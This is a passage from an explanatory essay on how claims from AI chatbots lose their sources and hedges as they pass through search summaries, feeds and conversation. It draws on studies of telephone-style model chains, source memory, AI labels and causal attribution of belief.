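Gemini accounts for much of that 31%. According to the EBU, 72% of its answers had a significant sourcing problem, compared with under 25% for each of the other three assistants. If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 17%.

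The assistants had improved a little within the year. ASIS International reports that 51% of answers to questions about BBC news had significant problems in a February 2025 BBC study, compared with 37% in the later EBU study. The 37% probably covers only the BBC's part of the EBU study, since the figure for all broadcasters was 45%.

These numbers have limitations. The journalists worked for organisations whose reporting the assistants were using, so they had an interest in marking strictly. The questions were all about news, and the assistants may do better or worse when they cite forums. The assistants also run on newer models now, so I'd treat the percentages as a record of how they performed in 2025.

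A wrong attribution does more harm to a trace than a missing one. The EBU is especially concerned about answers that credit a false claim to a publisher that never made it. If the search tool credited the chatbot's claim to a newspaper, the person who wrote the feed post might repeat the newspaper's name. The reader would then have more reason to believe the claim, and a fact-checker would start by searching the wrong archive.

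### What a correct citation leaves out

Suppose a search tool repeats a claim and links correctly to a forum post where it found the claim. The page shows a username, a date and 300 words, with no mention of a chatbot. The person behind the username could have written the words, pasted them from a chatbot or copied them from another site, and the link would be the same in each case.

An assistant could get a perfect score for sourcing even if most of its sources were AI-written. The classifier in Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit flagged about 16% of the pages that AI search tools cited as AI-written, and many of those citations may have been accurate. Several correct citations can also share one origin. If three of the pages cited in an answer took the claim from the same chatbot, the reader will count one source as three.

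A correct citation at least leads to a text long enough to test. If 69% of answers have no serious sourcing problem, and textGrain's detector detects 66% of lightly edited 400-token passages, both steps succeed about 46% of the time. This estimate assumes that the chatbot marked its answer, the forum post is still online and the fact-checker has access to the detector. A C2PA manifest that listed the chatbot's answer as an ingredient would make the test unnecessary, but only if the person who posted the answer had used software that kept the record.

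### Passing a text from model to model

The example has one AI summary, but a news story may go through several models before anyone reads it. Researchers study this with a version of the game of telephone, in which they give a text to a model, give its output to a fresh copy of the model, and repeat.

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) wrote a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries and marked 26 details in it. They passed it through a chain of 100 copies of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, each told to share the important parts with the next AI agent, and ran the chain 100 times. On average, 8.8 of the 26 details (34%) survived. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps, after which the text hardly changed. The final versions were about 50 words long.

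| Detail | Still present after 100 steps | Steps until half were gone |
|---|---|---|
| Place name | 100% | Over 100 |
| Organisation, sum of money, quantities | 50% or more | Over 100 |
| Vote count, dates, people's names | 25% to 50% | 7 to 57 |
| Percentages, quotations, durations | Under 25% | 1 to 3 |
| Claims and hedges | Under 25% | 1 |

The models kept what was happening and where, but soon dropped who had said what. In the original, a councilman who voted against the plan argues that the budget is "likely to increase". Without the hedge and the name, this becomes a statement that the budget will rise, and the reader can't tell that it came from an opponent of the plan.

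The bottom rows matter most for the example, because the text passes through only one summariser. A single step removed about half of the hedges in the library article. The search tool probably removes more, since it cuts the forum post to a fifth of its length in one step. If the chatbot had written that a treatment "may help some people", the search tool could easily shorten that to "it helps".

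Models can make a text sound less certain, too. Ghafouri and Ferrara also wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absurdly confident. Their assertiveness scores started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a scale of 0 to 10, and after 100 steps all ten were close to 4.4. The tone of a text that has been processed many times is therefore a poor guide to how sure its first author was.

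Disagreement also tended to disappear. A text on data privacy presented three points of view and attributed each to people who held it. After 100 steps, on average fewer than one of the three remained, and the texts had shifted towards general frameworks for thinking about the issue.

These results all come from one model and a handful of invented texts. The 100% for place names is based on a single word, "Riverside". The instruction to give the important parts probably explains much of the shortening too.

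Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, show how much the instruction matters. They ran 50-step chains with six models, 20 starting texts and three tasks, which were to rephrase the text, to take inspiration from it, or to continue it. They looked for *attractors*, meaning values that texts drift towards wherever they start. To find one, they fitted a straight line to the results:

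value at the end = I + s × value at the start

If s is between −1 and 1, starting each new chain with the previous chain's final text brings the value ever closer to the attractor's position, I / (1 − s). The attractor's strength is 1 − |s|. Suppose I is 40 words and s is 0.2. The attractor is then at 50 words with a strength of 0.8, so the starting length has little effect after a few chains. A 300-word text would come out of the first chain at 100 words, the second at 60 and the third at 52, while a 20-word text would grow to 44 and then 49.

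The attraction was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, so an intermediary with a narrow task distorts a text less than one with more freedom. Rude or hostile language disappeared almost at once in every condition. GPT-3.5 shortened texts on average, while GPT-4o-mini lengthened them, so relaying a text through AI does not always shorten it.

The facts can also change. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate English texts into another language and back up to 100 times. One text was originally a news item about a lorry driver fined after his load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrote off a £50,000 car. After ten rounds through Thai, a bus had received a $50,000 fine because of a large rock. After 100 rounds, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with the rock, followed by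 an explosion. The number 50,000 stayed the same throughout, but it no longer referred to the car's value.

Accuracy fell about five times as fast when text was translated through Thai as through French. When each round went through two to four languages, fewer than 8% of the facts still matched the original after ten rounds (30 to 50 translations). The models had seven to nine billion parameters, and current large models should do much better. Stricter instructions helped even these small models. When Mohamed and colleagues removed nearly all the randomness from the French chain, accuracy dipped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady.

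### When the models have several sources

A telephone chain gives each model a single text, but a search tool reads several pages that may disagree. In *When Generated Information Returns*, Yi Liu (2026) simulated small communities of AI writers that produced short articles over five rounds. Each writer received 12 items. Six repeated a false claim, two gave the correct account and two were neutral. The other two were articles from the previous round in one version of the simulation and fresh outside material in the other.

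When the models reused earlier articles, the share of final articles containing the complete false claim rose by 7.29 percentage points, but the share endorsing it fell by 8.33 points. The models were more likely to report the claim as something people said and less likely to assert it. The effect was small and varied between claims and models. With 12 claims, four models and two articles each, it amounts to a net seven more articles out of 96 containing the claim and eight fewer endorsing it, if each combination ran once.

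This looks like the opposite of the library experiment, where hedges were lost first. The likely reason is that these writers had conflicting accounts, and a model given conflicting accounts tends to report the disagreement. A model given only one account has no disagreement to report, so the search tool's summary should sound more certain if the forum post was the only page it found on the subject.

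Yi Liu then replaced the specific error in the earlier articles with vaguer wording. The error appeared about as often in the next articles as before, presumably because the outside material still contained it. Someone tracing an error in a summary may therefore find no single source whose removal would have kept it out.

It also matters whether each new version starts from the original or from the last summary. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Yibo Liu (2026) had AI agents play 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one condition, eight agents each played once and left a 300-character note for the next. After eight turns, the chain had learned about as much as a single agent with a full memory had after four.

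In the games with the largest losses, 70% to 82% of the loss disappeared when each writer could read the complete record of earlier games as well as the last note, even though the notes were no longer than before. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol included 47% of a game's facts in its notes when it had the full record, compared with 24% when it worked from the previous note alone. Summarising summaries therefore caused most of the loss, and the length limit caused much less.

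The percentages won't carry over to news, but the direction of the effect probably will. The agents were dealing with the rules of a game, and had to work those out for themselves. Someone who opened the forum post and wrote 25 words from it would probably keep more of what mattered than someone who cut down the 60-word summary, and could also link to the post. Pew's browsing records suggest that few people open the source.

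### Passing a story from person to person

Perez and colleagues trace the telephone method to the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who described it as serial reproduction in his 1932 book *Remembering*. One person read a story and wrote it down from memory, the next read that version, and so on. His best-known text was a Native American tale, "The War of the Ghosts". English readers made it shorter and more conventional with each retelling. They dropped the parts that made no sense to them and replaced unfamiliar details with familiar ones, changing canoes to boats, for example.

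Political news changes in similar ways. In *Modeling political information transmission as a game of telephone*, Taylor Carlson passed news along chains of people online and found that the amount of political information fell as it travelled. In *Through the Grapevine* (2019), Carlson followed information from official reports to news outlets and then to other people. The retellings were shorter, less precise and more biased than the articles. People learned less from another person's message about an article than from the article itself, unless the person who wrote the message was knowledgeable and shared their politics.

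The exception matters for the last step of the example because friends often share each other's politics. A well-informed reader might pass on most of the facts in the 25 words. But the search tool had already left most of the caveats out of its summary, so the reader can't pass those on.

People and models seem to change the tone of a text in opposite directions when they retell it. The American Marketing Association's *Playing the Broken Phone Game* describes how Melumad, Meyer and Kim had people retell news stories in sequence. The stories lost factual detail and became more opinionated and more negative. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains of models, the texts also lost detail, but they became less emotional and drifted towards moderate confidence. So the friend may hear a livelier and angrier claim than the one the search tool wrote, and nothing about it would suggest that an AI system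 was involved.

Information isn't always lost when people pass it along a chain. Yibo Liu describes an earlier experiment by Tessler and colleagues in which chains of eight people played unfamiliar video games, each leaving a message for the next player. The chains improved about as fast as individuals who could play as often as they liked. But each player could test the message against the game, while a friend who hears a claim that the reader saw somewhere has no such check.

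Sources are lost more often than content. Ghafouri and Ferrara list the loss of a claim's source among the well-documented effects of human retelling. This is partly because people forget, but even a reader with a perfect memory could name only the account that posted the 25 words, since each person knows, at best, the step before their own. For the chatbot's name to reach the friend, the person who posted the answer, the search tool, the author of the feed post and the reader would all have to pass it on. If each did so 70% of the time, which seems generous, the name would reach the friend 24% of the time.

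### AI-favoured words in human speech

People replace the wording when they retell a text, but some of an AI system's vocabulary might survive in how people talk. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for this in podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, and have since extended their data to April 2026. They kept 824,634 English-language episodes that a classifier judged unscripted, because a script could contain text pasted from a chatbot.

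The researchers first had GPT models edit human texts to find which words became more common. "Delve" was at or near the top of the list. To estimate how often podcasters would have used "delve" without ChatGPT, they combined other words whose frequency had matched it before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology episodes than estimated (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). Of the 36 words at the top of the list, 28 became more common in podcasts, 13 of them clearly so.

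An experiment with 496 people supports the idea that chatbots can cause such shifts. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

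This is good evidence about a population but very weak evidence about any one speaker. At the peak, about 100 of every 144 science podcasts that contained "delve" would have contained it without ChatGPT, so a listener who attributed the word to ChatGPT would have been wrong about 69% of the time. The experiment gives better odds, because the chatbot had used one of two known words only minutes earlier. Even then, if both words were equally natural, someone who heard a participant say "mug" could correctly guess the chatbot's word only about 72% of the time.

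Vocabulary can't date a sentence either. Use of "delve" in science podcasts peaked around the middle of 2024 and later fell to 15% below the expected level, so the same frequency can occur before and after the peak. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began to avoid the word once it became known as an AI word, and newer GPT models use it less too. A speaker may also have picked it up from a colleague or another podcast without ever using a chatbot.

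Suppose the reader in the example calls a study "meticulous" when telling the friend about it. The reader might have picked up the word from the feed post, from some other AI-written text last year or from a schoolteacher decades ago. Even if the word came from an AI system, the claim the reader is repeating may have come from somewhere else.

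## From a traced text to a person's belief

Suppose a fact-checker has proved that the 25-word feed post derives from the chatbot's answer, and the reader believes what the post says. To say that the system shaped the belief, the fact-checker must still show that the reader saw the post (an exposure link) and that it affected what the reader believes (an influence link). The easiest way to look for both is to ask the reader where the idea came from.

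### What people remember about their sources

In psychology, *source monitoring* means working out where a memory came from. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) set out the framework that still dominates research on it. People have to infer the source from what else they remember, such as how the page looked, where they were, how they felt, or the effort of working something out for themselves. When they remember too little of this, they go by how familiar the claim feels or how easily it comes to mind.

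An encyclopedia entry, also called *Source Monitoring*, gives the example of trying to remember whether a story about an alien invasion was in a tabloid or a news magazine. Those two look different, but every post in a feed appears in the same typeface on the same phone, so the reader has fewer cues for remembering where a story came from.

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested how well people remember a chatbot's contribution. They asked 184 people to come up with 40 short ideas for solving practical problems, such as plastic in the oceans, and then write a sentence about each idea. A chatbot helped with half the ideas and half the sentences. A week later, the participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written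 the sentence alone or with AI. The table shows how often they were right, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

| Idea | Sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| With AI | Alone | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Alone | With AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

In the second row, participants did worse than chance. Once they had put the chatbot's idea into their own words, they usually remembered it as their own. They were nearly as confident about these ideas (80 out of 100) as about ideas they had come up with and written up alone (85), so a fact-checker can't rely on a person's confidence to tell where an idea came from.

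Participants also misremembered which sentences they had seen. They said they remembered working on about 39% of the sentences that were new but dealt with familiar problems, even though each of those sentences contained a distinctive name. The experiment was about writing with AI, whereas someone who reads a news claim is unlikely to think they invented it. But they could easily credit it to the wrong account or newspaper.

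### Memory for AI labels

A label helps only if people notice it. *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* (König, Podszun and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 774 adults in Germany read a short ChatGPT text about nutrition. For about half of them, the text ended with the note "This text was written by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". The participants rated the text, drafted a message to a friend about it, and then answered whether it had mentioned who wrote it. Only 41.5% of those who had the note said that the text named an AI source. People with more education and more knowledge of nutrition were more likely to notice.

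Recall was much better in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a trial in which 1,500 people discussed policy issues with a chatbot. At the end of the survey, 97.8% of those who saw an AI label before the chat remembered it, but 29.5% of those who saw no label also reported one. This was a reasonable mistake, because nearly all of them knew they had been talking to a chatbot. The trial's question was also specifically about a label, whereas König and colleagues asked more generally whether the text had mentioned its author. In their study, only 6.9% of the people without a note said yes.

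At the trial's rates, if half of a group had seen a label, 77% of the people who reported seeing one would be right. If one in ten had seen a label, 27% would be right.

### The sleeper effect

People may also remember a claim after they stop connecting it with a reason to doubt it. Psychologists call this the *sleeper effect*. The idea dates from the Second World War, when researchers showed American soldiers an army propaganda film and found that it had changed opinions more after nine weeks than after five days.

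*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 data sets, mostly from experiments with university students. When a message came with a reason for doubt, such as an untrustworthy source, agreement with it later rose by 0.08 standard deviations on average, the same rise as among people who had never seen the message. When the message had a credible source, agreement fell by about 0.21 standard deviations. On a scale with a standard deviation of 20 points, these changes would be a rise of 1.6 points and a fall of 4.2.

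So on average, the doubted messages gained no more support than the passing of time alone would explain, but credible sources lost much of their advantage. The results varied a good deal between experiments. The rise in support for doubted messages was larger when both the message and the reason for doubt had a strong effect at first, or when the doubt came after the message. In a feed, the account's name appears above the post, while a correction usually comes later, in the replies. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* applies the same reasoning to warnings on false news, which may no longer help if a friend later sends the story without the warning.

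Forgetting the source may not be why a doubted message keeps or gains influence. In some early experiments, people could still name the untrustworthy source at the later session, even though the message had kept or slightly increased its influence. The researchers concluded that the claim had begun to come to mind without its source. If so, a reader who can name the right source when a fact-checker asks might not think of it when repeating the claim to a friend. The evidence for this explanation is thin, however, because only 22% of the data sets measured whether people remembered the reason for doubt.

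An "AI-generated" label may not create enough doubt to produce a sleeper effect. In König and colleagues' experiment, the label did not change how trustworthy people found the text, though most of them had missed it.

### What exposure records can show

Records made at the time don't depend on anyone's memory. But in the example, different companies might hold each person's record, and nobody has one for the friend.

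| Person | Possible record | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The person who asked the chatbot | The provider's log of the conversation | Whether they read the whole answer |
| The person who asked the search tool | The tool's log of the query and summary | Whether they read the summary |
| The reader of the feed post | The platform's record that the post was on screen | Who was holding the phone, and whether they read the post |
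| The friend | None | Whether the conversation took place, and what the reader said |

A platform that records how long a post stays on screen has better evidence of whether someone read it than one that records only that it appeared. At 240 words a minute, a 25-word post takes about six seconds to read. A reader probably didn't finish the post if it was visible for one second, but if it was visible for 30 seconds, they may have read it several times or put the phone down.

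A browser's history is less useful for feeds and summaries. It lists page addresses and visit times, but a feed can show hundreds of posts at one address. An AI summary may be worded differently the next time someone runs the search, so the address doesn't preserve what the person saw.

Nearly all such records miss speech, screenshots in encrypted group chats, posts seen on an office computer, and anything the person saw on a relative's tablet under the relative's account. A record is therefore good evidence that a post was on someone's screen, but the lack of one is weak evidence that they never came across the claim.

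To build a fuller history, someone would have to join the platform, browser and chatbot records through a shared identifier such as an email address. The combined file could show that a person asked a chatbot about a symptom on Monday, read about a disease on Tuesday and joined a patients' group on Wednesday. Nobody knows in advance which claims will matter, so the companies would have to keep these files on everyone. An output registry already requires a provider to keep private conversations, and joined exposure records would extend the surveillance to people who have never used a chatbot.

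Many purposes don't require a joined file. Pew's study of search habits and Agarwal and Sen's experiment each used browsing data from only about a thousand people. A platform that wants to correct the feed post can use its own records to show a correction to every account that had the post on screen. It doesn't need to identify those accounts to the chatbot's provider or know whether anyone believed the post.

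### Whether the person would believe it anyway

Even a perfect record of who saw a post doesn't show whether it affected what they believe. The post influenced a reader's belief if the reader believes its claim now and wouldn't have believed it without seeing the post. Nobody can observe the same reader both with and without the post, so researchers have to compare groups of readers.

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) gives the mathematics of the *probability of necessity* (PN), the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without a particular cause, given that both occurred. Here, PN is the chance that someone who saw the post and believes the claim would not have believed it without seeing the post.

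Suppose a platform shows the post to one random group and hides it from another. Later, 30% of the first group and 24% of the second believe the claim. Out of every 100 people who saw the post, about 24 would have believed the claim anyway, so the post accounts for 6 of the 30 believers:

PN = (0.30 − 0.24) / 0.30 = 0.20

So 20% of the exposed believers believe the claim because of the post, but the trial doesn't show which ones. Without other evidence, the best estimate for any one of the 30 is a one-in-five chance that the post caused the belief. A message in which the reader made the claim before seeing the post would be stronger evidence about that reader than the trial is.

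The 20% rests on two assumptions. The first, which Tian and Pearl call *exogeneity*, is that the two groups would have been equally likely to believe the claim if neither had seen the post. Random assignment ensures this, apart from chance differences. The second, *monotonicity*, is that seeing the post never stops anyone from believing the claim. The trial can't establish this, because any people the post dissuaded would cancel out some of those it persuaded. All three rows of this table would give the same 24% and 30%.

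| Put off by the post, per 100 people | Won over by it | Exposed believers who owe their belief to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| 10 | 16 | 16 of 30 (53%) |
| 24 | 30 | 30 of 30 (100%) |

Without the second assumption, Tian and Pearl's formula gives only a range, from 20% to 100%. The top of that range is hard to believe, because the post would have to dissuade everyone who would otherwise have agreed. Kumkale and Albarracín also found almost no sign that messages backfired, even when they came with a reason for doubt. But their results are group averages, which can rise even when a message dissuades some people, so it is safer to say "at least 20%".

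Chance differences between the groups also make the 20% uncertain. With 1,000 people in each group, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 31%. If some of the people who didn't see the post heard the claim from someone who did, the 24% is too high and the trial underestimates the post's effect.

According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often held a product responsible for an injury only if it at least doubled the risk. Doubling the risk corresponds to a PN of 50% and the legal standard of "more probable than not". The post multiplied the rate of belief by only 1.25. To meet that standard, it would have had to raise belief from 24% to more than 48%, which would be a very large effect for 25 words.

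### People who looked for the text because they agreed

Outside a trial, people choose much of what they read. Suppose 25 people in every 100 open the post, and 15 of them believe the claim. Of the 75 who don't open the post, 15 also believe the claim. Applying the same formula to these belief rates of 60% and 20% gives a PN of 67%, but many who opened the post may have done so because they already agreed.

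Tian and Pearl show how to correct for this by adding an experiment. Suppose the platform hides the post from a random group, and 27 in every 100 of them believe the claim, compared with 30 in every 100 when people are free to open it. If the post never puts anyone off, and people who wouldn't have opened it are unaffected, the missing three believers must be people who would have opened it. The post therefore accounts for 3 of the 15 believers who opened it, or 20%:

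PN = (0.30 − 0.27) / 0.15 = 0.20

Agarwal and Sen's experiment had this kind of design but measured clicks. Researchers could measure beliefs in the same way by adding a survey.

An ordinary trial can also underestimate a text's effect on the people who choose to read it. Tian and Pearl give an invented example in which a drug raises deaths in a trial from 14 to 16 per thousand, so it seems to have caused 12.5% of the deaths among those who took it. But data on patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug show that all the users who died would have survived without it, because terminal patients had avoided it. Similarly, people who look for a text may be unusually open to persuasion by it. A trial that shows the text to everyone would average their response with that of people who would never have opened it.

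### The same claim from two systems

The definition gives an odd result when either of two sources would have been enough to convince the reader. Suppose the reader saw the feed post and also got the claim from a second chatbot. If one were removed, the reader would still believe the claim because of the other. By the definition, then, neither influenced the belief, even though the reader wouldn't hold it if both were removed.

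A trial with four groups could reveal this. Suppose 24% of people believe the claim when they see neither text, and 30% believe it whether they see the post, the second chatbot's answer or both. Among people who saw both, removing either text alone leaves belief at 30%, so the PN for each is zero. Removing both lowers belief to 24%, so their joint PN is 20%. Each company could truthfully say that its own system made no difference to these people, but anyone who wanted to change the belief would have to correct both systems.

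The order of events also matters. If the post convinced the reader on Monday and the second chatbot repeated the claim on Thursday, most people would say the post caused the belief. The test gives the same answer for the reader's belief on Tuesday, but not for the belief on Friday, because by then the second chatbot would have convinced the reader without the post. Dated exposure records would help establish the order. Tian and Pearl acknowledge that measures like PN are too crude for causes that work through several stages, where the definition has to include the process in between.

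The two texts may also share an origin. If the second chatbot had found the claim in the same forum post, neither text would exist without the first chatbot's answer. That answer would then have a PN of 20%, even though each later text has a PN of zero. The reader probably doesn't know about the shared origin and may count the two texts as independent confirmation. *The Trajectory of Truth* describes one explanation for why repeated statements seem truer, which is that people forget where they first encountered a statement and attribute its familiarity to another source. Tracing the origin can correct that mistake even when nobody can measure the influence.

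### A claim that the system took from a person

The chatbot may also have repeated a journalist's claim in its own words. A watermark would then correctly identify the chatbot's provider, but the claim came from the journalist's article. If the reader would never have seen the article, they wouldn't hold the belief without the chatbot, or without the journalist whose claim it repeated. Both can have a PN of 100%, so these percentages aren't shares of blame that must add up to 100%.

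To find out what the AI system contributed, researchers would have to compare its version with the original. Suppose 24% of people believe the claim without reading anything, 28% after reading the journalist's careful sentence, and 30% after reading a version in which the chatbot has dropped "may". Reading the claim accounts for four of the six percentage points, and dropping "may" accounts for the other two. If the article was wrong, correcting only the chatbot would leave other readers and other AI systems with the same error. If the article was right and the chatbot exaggerated it, the chatbot's provider is the one to contact.

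### Measuring influence on groups

Researchers can measure how AI-written text affects opinion without tracing anyone's belief. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports a randomised study of messages about public policy. Participants were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, told that a human policy expert did, or shown no label. The messages were almost equally persuasive in all three cases. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes what appears to be the same study, in which messages moved the policy views of more than 1,500 Americans by almost 10 points on average. Most participants believed the labels, so the labels didn't fail merely because people ignored or distrusted them.

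In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, telling some participants that the chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive. If that result holds up, knowing that someone wants to change their mind protects readers better than knowing that an AI system chose the words. Watermarks and output registries don't record anyone's intentions.

These effects may be larger than those of a feed post, because participants in a study read what the researchers give them, while people skip most of a feed. A platform could still run the earlier trial on its own users. If a million people like those in the trial saw the post, the six-point difference would mean about 60,000 more believers than if none of them had seen it. This net figure holds even if the post turned some people against the claim, and the platform could report it without identifying any reader.
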